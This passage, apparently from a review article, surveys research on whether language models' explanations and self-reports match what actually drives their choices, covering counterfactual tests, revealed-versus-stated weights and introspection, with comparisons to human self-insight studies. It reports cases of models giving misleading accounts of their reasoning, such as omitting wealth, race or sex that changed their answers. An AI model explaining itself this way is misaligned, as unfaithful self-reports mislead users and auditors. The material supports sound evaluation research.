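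GPT-4o finds the concepts, edits the questions and reads the explanations, and the model under test answers each version 50 times. For the bake sale, GPT-4o's own results were:

| Concept | Causal effect | Explanation-implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The language model's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answer, and never cited their wealth, which affected it a great deal. The plain correlation between the columns is −0.50. A correlation based on only three concepts is unreliable, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that borrows information from other questions, which gives −0.34, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.92 to 0.28.

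They ran the method on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The intervals overlap heavily, so the table doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 explained itself best. The individual mismatches are more informative. On the social questions, both GPT models regularly cited people's behaviour and left out their identity, regardless of the actual effects. In a medical case about a cheerleader who had collapsed, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never gave it as a reason and always cited her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect.

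The score can miss two kinds of error. The divergence measures how much the answers changed but not in which direction, so a model could score well with an explanation that experience helped an applicant when it had counted against them. A correlation also ignores scale, so explanations that mention every concept at a tenth of the appropriate rate could get a perfect score.

### Relating influence to mention

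*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler comparison that needs no list of concepts. The researchers insert a random adjective or adverb into a question, run the model again in a fresh context, and record whether its answer changes and whether its new explanation mentions the word. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B was asked whether a description of an older man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. At first it gave a probability of almost 100 per cent that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave a 94 per cent probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping and didn't mention "greyish".

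An obvious score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention. But a model could get full marks by copying the whole question into every explanation, which would reveal nothing about what mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore use the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
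|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Did not change the answer | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Phi multiplies the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

$$\phi = \frac{20 \times 40 - 10 \times 30}{\sqrt{30 \times 70 \times 50 \times 50}} = \frac{500}{2291} \approx 0.22$$

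The explanations mentioned two thirds of the influential words but also 43 per cent of the words that made no difference, so a mention is weak evidence that a word mattered. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes another score that can be misleadingly high. It is 1 minus the share of all insertions that were both influential and unmentioned, or 0.90 here. This score gets closer to 1 as influential insertions become rarer, however poor the explanations are.

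Phi can be low simply because few insertions are influential. On one data set, only 1.4 per cent of the insertions changed Qwen's answer. At that rate, phi in the example would fall from 0.22 to 0.06, even with the same mention rates of 67 and 43 per cent. A difference in phi between two models may therefore reflect how often random words change their answers. To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues also ask for explanations of different lengths and calculate a score from the two mention rates alone. The score runs from 0.5 to 1. With the single pair of rates in the example, it would be 0.62 whether phi was 0.22 or 0.06.

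Checking whether an explanation contains a word is also a crude test. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the measure based on changes in the answer's probability, notes that the word check misses synonyms and ignores how an explanation uses a word. An explanation that called the building "greyish" without linking the colour to the answer would count as a mention. These flaws matter more when developers optimise the score, as in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, which rewards agreement between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation.

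Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones scored higher on every measure they used. The small study by Matton and colleagues shows no such trend, and the choice of questions may explain the difference. Training may discourage a model from reporting that someone's wealth or gender changed its answer, but there is little such pressure against reporting that a random adverb changed its answer to a common-sense question. Siegel and colleagues warn that their tasks contain little conflict between a plausible explanation and a faithful one.

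## Do the weights a model reports match the weights its choices reveal?

A researcher with hundreds of similar decisions can also fit a behavioural model to them and compare the weights it reveals with the priorities the language model reports. Psychologists have long done this with people's judgments. The comparison is easiest to interpret when the researcher invents the options, as in the hotel experiments.

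Freedman and Toni tested this by giving models decisions to make. In one set of problems, a model had to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each drug was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. Two other sets dealt with public policies and software. The objectives, such as the best five-year outcome for patients, were deliberately vague so that no single set of priorities would be correct.

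The study covered eight settings: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The researchers showed each problem in four versions, which varied the attribute order and swapped the options, and ran each version three times. For every theme and setting, they fitted the behavioural model to 4,800 choices on 400 problems and tested it on 1,200 choices on 100 new ones.

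### From weights to a revealed driver

The behavioural model is the charity's logistic regression with four attributes. A step from low to medium, or from medium to high, counts as one point. Suppose the fitted weights are the invented ones in the table. Suppose also that drug A is better on efficacy and safety, worse on adherence and equal on durability.

| Attribute | Weight | A's lead over B | Contribution |
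|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Adherence | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Safety | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Durability | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions sum to 0.9. With an intercept of zero, the model picks A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.9}} \approx 0.71$$

The behavioural model therefore predicts A. Efficacy is the revealed driver of this choice because it supports A more than any other attribute does. The driver depends on the case as well as on the weights. If the drugs were equal on efficacy, the sum would be −0.3, the model would predict B, and the driver would be adherence, even though efficacy would still have the largest weight.

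Freedman and Toni compared this driver with the attribute the model named alongside its choice, and with the attribute it scored as most decisive in a fresh context. They ignored the scores for attributes on which the options were equal. The scoring prompt doesn't mention a choice, so a model could reasonably score the attributes by how decisive they ought to be.

### How often the reports matched

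| Theme | Choices predicted | Named attribute matched the driver | Top-scored attribute matched the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% | 63.3% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% | 54.1% |
| All | 80.4% | 61.0% | 61.3% |

The fitted weights capture something about the models' priorities, since a rule that weights all attributes equally predicted only 69.2 per cent of the choices. The reported weights capture less about those priorities, and the two methods did about equally well.

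The match varies widely around the average, depending on the model and theme. GPT-5-mini with reasoning named the revealed driver in 85.2 per cent of the policy cases, while GPT-5-nano without reasoning did so in 36.8 per cent of the software cases. Reasoning improved the match in every theme for three of the four models and worsened it in every theme for Ministral. But the behavioural model predicted only about 65 per cent of the choices Ministral made with reasoning, so the revealed driver is doubtful in those cases.

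The 61 per cent depends partly on how well the behavioural model predicts the language model's choices, because the main analysis takes the driver from the predicted choice. When the prediction is wrong, the driver is a strength of the option that the language model rejected, so a report that names a strength of the chosen option can't match it. If models always name a strength of the chosen option, at most 80.4 per cent of reports could match, and 61.0 is about 76 per cent of that maximum.

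However, an informed guess would often match too. Someone who knew only the options and the choice could name any attribute on which the chosen option was better, and often there was just one. If the three levels were equally common, the chosen option had one such strength in about 43 per cent of cases, two in 46 per cent and three in 11 per cent, based on the study's figure for how often models chose the option with more strengths. A random guess among the strengths would then match the attribute that drove the choice roughly 70 per cent of the time, so the average report was only a little better than a guess of this kind. GPT-5-mini with reasoning was far better on the policy problems, at about 96 per cent after the same adjustment, and GPT-5-nano without reasoning was far worse on software, at about 43 per cent.

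A mismatch also matters less when two attributes contribute nearly the same amount. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions to the actual choice. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0 per cent of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps, and still differed in 11.0 per cent in the quarter with the largest. For the decisiveness scores, disagreement fell from 55.3 to 18.8 per cent. Part of this improvement is automatic, since an option with a single strength tends to have a large gap and leaves the model little else to name.

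The choice of behavioural model doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. Two versions with more flexibility gave match rates of 60.9 and 60.5 per cent for the named attributes. The mismatch also appeared in a six-attribute problem about protecting a hospital from cyberattacks. The behavioural model predicted 84.7 per cent of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0 per cent of Qwen's in that problem, but the named attributes matched in 64.4 and 56.0 per cent of cases.

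As a control, the researchers replaced the durability of the drugs with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. Models named this attribute in at most 0.3 per cent of cases, and their choices revealed it as the driver in at most 1.6 per cent. So neither the choices nor the reports were arbitrary. But the control provides little evidence about whether the models know their own priorities, because anyone asked about drugs would dismiss the label's border.

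### What the decisiveness scores measured

If two drugs are equally durable, durability can't have determined the choice between them, so its decisiveness score should be zero. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen nearly always gave zero in such cases when they used reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and Qwen gave a positive score about 88 per cent of the time, as did Ministral with reasoning. The average score was about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for attributes on which the options differed.

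These models seem to have mixed an attribute's general importance with its role in the particular case. This does not affect the match rates, because the researchers set the scores of tied attributes to zero. But an auditor who read the raw scores might conclude that durability helped drug A in the worked example, when it contributed nothing.

The scores were also more repeatable than the named attributes, but no more accurate. Across the twelve answers to each problem (four versions, three runs each), the top-scored attribute was the same in 68.7 per cent of pairs of answers, and the named attribute was the same in 62.4 per cent. The most common top-scored attribute matched the revealed driver in 56.4 per cent of problems, compared with 57.2 per cent for the most common named attribute.

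### Testing the stated and revealed attributes

When a language model names safety as the deciding factor and the behavioural model identifies efficacy, the behavioural model could be wrong. Freedman and Toni checked this in three combinations of model and theme. They found 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the one that drove the actual choice, and in each case they either deleted one attribute from both options or set it to medium for both.

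| Change | Choice changed after editing the revealed driver | Choice changed after editing the stated attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set both options to medium | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The behavioural model was usually better at predicting what would change the decision. The stated attributes may still have had some influence, but the 36 per cent figure probably overstates it, because some choices would have changed anyway. Across all settings, two answers to versions of the same unedited problem picked different options about 27 per cent of the time. That noise affects both columns, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

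These results come from small models and artificial problems in which only four labelled attributes were relevant, so a model could go wrong only by picking the wrong one. In a real application, it could also leave out a cause that nobody had listed, such as the order of the files. But real applications also contain more information to reason about, and larger models may report on their choices better, so the 61 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

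### Stated costs and implied costs

Some decisions depend less on the attributes of the options than on which mistake would be worse. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied such decisions using medical cases in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* The models read a short description of a patient and judged whether the patient had structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or, for crying infants, colic. They could answer yes or no, or indicate that they couldn't decide, which the researchers counted as deferring.

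In a separate query, each model estimated the probability $p$ that the patient had the condition. The expected cost of each action is then

$$L_{\text{yes}} = (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad L_{\text{no}} = p\,c_{FN}, \qquad L_{\text{defer}} = c_{\text{defer}}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive (a false alarm) and $c_{FN}$ that of a false negative (a missed diagnosis).

Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 0.2, and the harm of a false alarm is 1. If the harm of a missed diagnosis is 5, saying no has an expected harm of 1.0 and saying yes 0.8, so yes is better. If the harm of a missed diagnosis is 2, saying no has an expected harm of only 0.4, so no is better. A model that says no at this probability is acting as if a missed diagnosis were less than four times as bad as a false alarm. Decisions at many different probabilities narrow the range of possible values for this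 ratio.

Real decisions are noisier than this, so the researchers assumed that a model chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-L_a}}{\sum_b e^{-L_b}}$$

and looked for the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the costs have a meaning here. The ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost plays the part of a revealed weight.

They also asked each model for its view of the costs, both for the condition in general and for a specific patient. They then counted how often the actual decision was the one with the lowest expected cost:

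| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs fitted to the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often don't describe their own costs accurately. Compared with the fitted costs, the stated costs tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed diagnosis was than a false alarm. But for Llama, the costs stated for the patient matched its decisions almost as often as the fitted ones did.

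The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers fitted and scored them on the same decisions. This advantage may be small, since there were so few costs to estimate. The fitted costs can still match fewer decisions than the stated ones, because the fitting method maximises the likelihood of the decisions, not the number of exact matches. For the crying infants, the costs that GPT-5 with high reasoning stated for each patient matched 65.0 per cent of its decisions, while the fitted costs matched 60.8 per cent.

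Fitted costs can also score highly just because a model almost always makes the same choice. For diabetes, the fitted costs matched 98.6 per cent of GPT-5's decisions with minimal reasoning, and its stated costs matched none. A model that nearly always defers would produce this pattern, since a deferral cost close to zero predicts constant deferral. Yamin and colleagues report that some models deferred almost every time under the basic prompt. A match produced this way is little evidence of how the model compares a missed diagnosis with a false alarm.

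The wording of the prompt makes it harder to interpret the results as failures of self-knowledge. It asked what the relative costs "should be", not which costs the model had used, and the general version framed the task as helping to design a decision support system. A doctor might sincerely say that a missed diagnosis should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still decide differently in practice. The mismatch shows that a model's stated principles are a poor guide to its decisions, but the model hasn't necessarily misreported its own behaviour.

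The model may not have a single set of costs to report. When the researchers added the model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt, its choices became more decisive and the fitted costs changed substantially. Between 85 and 100 per cent of its decisions then agreed with the newly fitted costs. The revealed weights therefore describe the model under a particular prompt, and a report collected under another prompt may describe different weights.

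Stating the desired weights in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model's choices will follow them. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction but often stopped short or went too far, and some moved the wrong way. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, described an institution's past weights in the prompt and measured how similar the model's fitted weights were to them, on a scale from −1 to 1. They tested ten models on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and five on historical credit decisions from Germany. For the court, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose from −0.21 to about 0.70. For the credit decisions, no model got above 0.21. Low similarity is not always a fault there, since the past credit decisions had put weight on applicants' sex and foreign-worker status.

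### Explanations that help an observer

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. It tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a changed version of the original question, rather than whether the model named the right attribute. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this kind of test counterfactual simulation.

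The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained its answers. The researchers paired each case with another from the same data that differed in at most two features. They also included dilemmas about self-driving cars, which they paired by changing the numbers of people involved. The study used 7,000 pairs in total.

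Five other language models then predicted the answer to the second case. They always saw the first case and the answer to it, but saw the explanation only in one of two attempts. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent. That is 9.6 of a possible 27.5 points, or a normalised gain of about 35 per cent. All 18 models had a positive normalised gain, ranging from 11.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Repeating the analysis with different prompts and predictors gave the same overall result.

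The study calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors read it and still got the answer wrong. This happened in 5.8 to 15.1 per cent of cases for the ten models with published rates, and the two smallest models had the highest rates. The label is a little harsh, because the predictors might also have been wrong without the explanation. A good explanation can also look misleading if the model answers inconsistently.

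In the income data, such failures were about one and a half times as common when the two people differed in education. Differences in sex, race or age barely affected the failure rate, although models have reason not to mention race or sex. For breast cancer, the failure rate was 1.83 times as high when the patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The models seem to have had more trouble explaining how they used complicated, relevant information than admitting to a bias.

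Individual cases do show models leaving sensitive attributes out of their explanations, as Matton and colleagues found in the bake sale example. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. In an income case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention race or marital status in its explanation, although changing them changed its answer.

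The gains also depend heavily on the topic, averaging 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, every Gemma 3 model's explanations made predictions worse, with a normalised gain of −30.4 per cent for the 12-billion-parameter version. An auditor who relied on the average across topics would be misled about the dilemmas, which are the kind of decision people most want explained.

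### Where the predictive gain comes from

Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8 per cent of the time without the explanation and 20.4 per cent with it. Any text that made the original answer sound well founded might have some of this effect. Better predictors had less to correct, with Gemini 3 Flash improving by about 5 percentage points and Qwen3-32B by about 12.

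To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In the main comparison, the substitute explanations produced average gains of 28.0 to 33.2 per cent, depending on the family, compared with 30.2 to 35.9 per cent for the models' own. Another capable model's explanations could therefore produce most of the gain, and only the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points seem specific to a model explaining itself.

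That small average difference can matter a lot in a single case. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a second employee, who had been there longer and was better educated. All five predictors were right when they read the model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

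Predictors can also fail to use a good explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) had language models predict the output of simpler text classifiers, using test sets on which the classifier was wrong half the time. Given only the task description and the category names, the predictors were right more than 70 per cent of the time on several data sets. Explanations of the classifier changed few of their predictions. A small gain in accuracy from an explanation may therefore mean that the predictor relied on its own knowledge of the task, even though the explanation contained useful information.

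Knowledge of the task is less useful when a model behaves strangely. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected behaviours, mostly from prompts in real conversations. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". None of three tools that describe a model's internal activity helped a predictor foresee the effects of such edits. This shows how hard it is to explain behaviour usefully when the cause isn't one of a few labelled attributes, though the tools aren't self-explanations.

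### How a partial mismatch can still help prediction

A model's reports can improve predictions of its choices on average even if they fairly often give the wrong attribute. In the two-drug example, we can assume that the model always makes its likelier choice. An observer who is told which attribute mattered most then expects the model to choose A whenever A is better on that attribute, and B otherwise.

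| Change to the options | New sum | Model's choice | Prediction after hearing "efficacy" | Prediction after hearing "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loses its lead on efficacy | −0.3 | B | B | A |
| A loses its lead on safety | 0.3 | A | A | B |
| B loses its lead on adherence | 1.8 | A | A | A |
| A gains a lead on durability | 1.3 | A | A | A |

The accurate report gives four correct predictions and the inaccurate one gives two. An observer without a report might count the attributes on which each drug is better. This method predicts the last two choices correctly, but the first two changes produce ties and the observer has to guess, so the observer is right 75 per cent of the time on average across all four changes.

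If the report is accurate in 61 per cent of such cases and names safety in the rest, the observer's average accuracy is

$$0.61 \times 100\% + 0.39 \times 50\% = 80.5\%$$

This is 5.5 points better than having no report, a normalised gain of 22 per cent. The gain occurs even though the report is wrong in 39 per cent of cases and does harm whenever it is wrong. In this example, reports help on average as long as more than half are accurate.

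Unlike a single word, a real explanation can also mention several attributes, give the direction of each and describe a combination, as Claude did for the employee. Freedman and Toni would count an explanation that lists both efficacy and safety in the wrong order as a mismatch, but an observer would still learn most of what matters from it.

Prediction tests are also more likely to miss an explanation that names the wrong cause, because features in real data often change together. Employees who have stayed longer, for example, tend to be older and better paid, so an explanation that credits salary when the model relied on time at the company will often still give the right prediction for the next employee. Freedman and Toni built their options so that one attribute could improve while another got worse, which makes this kind of error easier to detect.

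## When a report is accurate, does the model have access to itself or is it guessing?

An accurate report may be only a good guess. Psychologists faced this problem with people's reports in the 1970s and compared those reports with outsiders' guesses. Researchers now make the same comparison with language models.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people usually explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering how they made it. In one study, passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

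In another study, students reversed cause and effect when explaining why they disliked a teacher. They watched an interview in which he behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version rated his accent, looks and mannerisms as irritating, and said these traits had made them dislike him. The traits were the same in both versions, so the dislike must have lowered the ratings (a halo effect).

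### Reports and guesses about a job applicant

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the argument more directly. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied four details in the file: whether it described the applicant as attractive, praised her academic record, mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how these five factors had influenced each rating.

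A group of observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how someone's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her. The table shows how the participants' reports correlated with the true effects of the details and with the observers' guesses.

| Rating | Reports and true effects | Reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
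| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence. But the observers' guesses about those influences correlated with the true effects at 0.98, since it is common knowledge that an excellent academic record makes a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

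The experiment is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it first appears. The observers already reached 0.98 on intelligence, so the participants had almost no room to do better. The correlations compare averages across people, so they don't show whether individuals knew their own quirks, and each covers only five details. Each participant read just one version of the file, but the true effect of the coffee was measured by comparing groups who had read different versions. Nisbett and Wilson grant that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show that people could never report accurately.

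### What people know about their own weights

Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein of work comparing experts' reported weights with those fitted to their judgements. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists or stockbrokers, and the review found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison.

Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all of the studies also found some agreement. They attributed it to training, since a clinical psychologist learns which test scores should count towards a diagnosis and could state those weights before seeing any patients. To rule out this explanation, they suggested comparing an expert's reported weights with what the same expert had said beforehand, or with the weights the expert would attribute to an average colleague.

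A discrepancy can also make self-insight look worse than it is. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that the regression and the questionnaire both have to recover the person's way of judging, and a failure in either looks like poor self-insight. Recognition tests avoid part of this problem. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people could often recognise their own fitted weights among those of others. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They recognised their stated policy no better than the one fitted by regression, so part of the difficulty may be putting weights into words.

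The best recent evidence is more favourable to people. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had about 300 people per study make 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

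About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations without these people were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues paired the choosers with observers, who saw all 100 choices and earned a bonus for accuracy. The choosers had no bonus, yet their average correlation was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. Observers of a similar age, race or background to the chooser did no better than other observers, which makes it less likely that the choosers relied on theories about people like themselves.

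These results are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people were deliberately comparing, and told them at the start to notice how they chose. People may know how much a kitchen mattered to them without knowing that they favour whatever is on the right. The choosers could also remember their deliberations, but a language model answering in a fresh conversation has no such memory, so we can't apply the human results to it.

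### One accurate report, four possible sources

Suppose a model makes 100 choices between drugs. Safety is the deciding factor in 70 of them and efficacy in the other 30. If the model names safety every time, its reports are 70 per cent accurate. A second model that was not shown the choices could match that accuracy by also naming safety every time, so the first model's accuracy is not evidence that it has access to itself.

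*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that calls itself a "transformer-based language model". The statement is true, but the model produces it because of its training, without inspecting its own architecture. The report therefore lacks grounding, which is causal dependence on the internal process it describes. It also lacks privileged access, which is the model's ability to use information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs does not have.

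The two can come apart. The table lists four ways in which a model might correctly report that safety mattered most in its choices.

| Source of the report | Would it change if the model began to favour efficacy? | Could an outsider do as well? |
|---|---|---|
| What people usually say about drugs | No | Yes |
| The model's earlier choices, visible in the conversation | Yes, once the choices changed | Yes, by reading them |
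| A self-description learned in training | Only if training changed the description too | Not without knowing about the training or the choices |
| The processing that compares the drugs | Yes | Not from the same text alone |

When a model reads its own earlier choices, its report depends on its decision process, but only through text that anyone can read. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* excludes such cases by requiring the influence on the report to stay inside the network. A learned self-description may contain information that an outsider lacks, but the decision process can change while the report stays the same. Geiping (2026) describes a similar concern in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, that a network may form a parallel structure that matches the state in question but doesn't depend on it.

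We have to define how much an outsider may do before comparing their guess with the model's report becomes unfair. An outsider with thousands of a model's choices, as Freedman and Toni had, might know the factors' weights better than the model could report them. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes computation into account, counting a process as introspection if it is more reliable than one available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a report that takes one query is compared with a guess that also takes one query.

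### Controls for guessing

The simplest control is to ask another model to predict the same decision or name its main cause. If it does as well, the first model's accuracy can be explained without assuming it has access to itself. For the charity, this would mean showing a different model the two files and the ranking, then asking which attribute probably decided the choice. Freedman and Toni's results allow a rough version of this check. On average, the attributes their models named were only slightly more accurate than a random pick among the chosen option's strengths.

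When training has given a model new preferences, comparing it with the version from before the training can help show whether its reports are guesses. Suppose a developer trains a model to favour cheap drugs. If the original version already names price as the main factor, the trained model may do so for the same reason, regardless of what it learned. The developer can make guessing harder by drawing the preferences at random, as Plunkett and colleagues did in 2025 with models that chose on behalf of invented characters. Common sense would not help a model guess a random preference, such as a dislike of large refrigerators.

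Geiping applies the same idea to facts about the network's internal operation. Some networks contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Geiping asks models which expert ranked highest for a particular word in a particular layer. One of the models has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right about 0.4 per cent of the time, and models can't infer the answer from people's writing. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer such questions through training, but this doesn't show what they could report beforehand.

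### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to predict properties of its own answers, and trained a second model to make the same predictions from the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it had information the record did not contain.

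The advantage didn't extend to long answers or to the model's tendency to agree with users, and the training didn't improve results on other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues note that the model could succeed by simulating itself, that is, by computing the answer it would give and then identifying the property it was asked about.

Simulation would be a form of privileged access, but it is less useful for reporting weights than for predicting choices. To predict whether it would choose drug A, a model can compute that one choice. To find out how much safety counts, it would have to compute its choices for several pairs of drugs that differ in safety and compare them. Success at predicting choices is therefore weak evidence that a model can report the weights behind them.

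A model could also report on itself more accurately than another model could, without any access to itself, if its guesses resemble its choices. Suppose a model learned from many reviews by people who hate noisy washing machines. It might choose quiet machines and also assume that most buyers prefer them. Its guess about itself would then be better than another model's guess, because the reviews had influenced both the choice and the report. The reviews would be a confounder, and the report would not depend on the decision.

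*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for this by comparing nearly identical models. A model that knows grammar should assign a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. The researchers measured these probabilities and asked the models which sentences were acceptable. A second task involved predicting words.

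If a model consults its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model. The study tested 21 open models and found no such advantage. Many of the models were small by current standards, and nobody had trained them to predict themselves, so this finding is compatible with Binder and colleagues' result. The study does show that guessing can look like access when a model is compared with a very different one.

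### The temperature test

Song and colleagues reached a similar result with temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Comșa and Shanahan had described a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly inferred whether its temperature was high or low. They counted this as a modest form of introspection because the temperature had affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

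Song and colleagues varied the kind of sentence a model had to write before reporting its temperature. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), the model generally reported a high temperature at every setting after writing a "crazy" sentence, and generally reported a low one after writing a "factual" sentence. The reports followed the style of the writing, and a different model given the same prompt and text could estimate the temperature just as well.

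Temperature takes effect after the network has computed its scores for the next token. The network could detect it only from the text, if the tokens there were less likely than the ones it would have favoured. The failure with temperature shows how easily a plausible cue can produce the right answer, but it doesn't show that reports of decision weights must fail too, because those weights, unlike temperature, describe what happens inside the network.

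### Labels taken from inside the network

Some researchers have tried to make guessing impossible by asking the model about its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show that this doesn't rule out guessing. They re-examined a study in which Llama-3.1-8B read sentences about good and bad behaviour, such as telling a baby you love her or hate her. The experimenters used the model's activations to sort the sentences into two groups. After seeing some examples, the model could predict the group of a new sentence.

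The groups largely followed the meaning of the sentences, so the model could have learned to sort good behaviour from bad. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before defining the groups, the groups still matched a direction in the model's activations but no longer matched anything in the text. The model's accuracy then fell nearly to what it would have scored by always choosing the larger group.

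Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a test of conflicting beliefs. A prompt might contradict a known fact, for instance by saying that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict which of three levels its internal preference for one of the two answers would fall into. They compared its predictions with those of a simple classifier that received only the network's initial codes for "France" and "Rome", not the rest of the prompt.

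| Model | Preference measured | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | For the true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | For the false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | For the true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | For the false answer | 42% | 50% |

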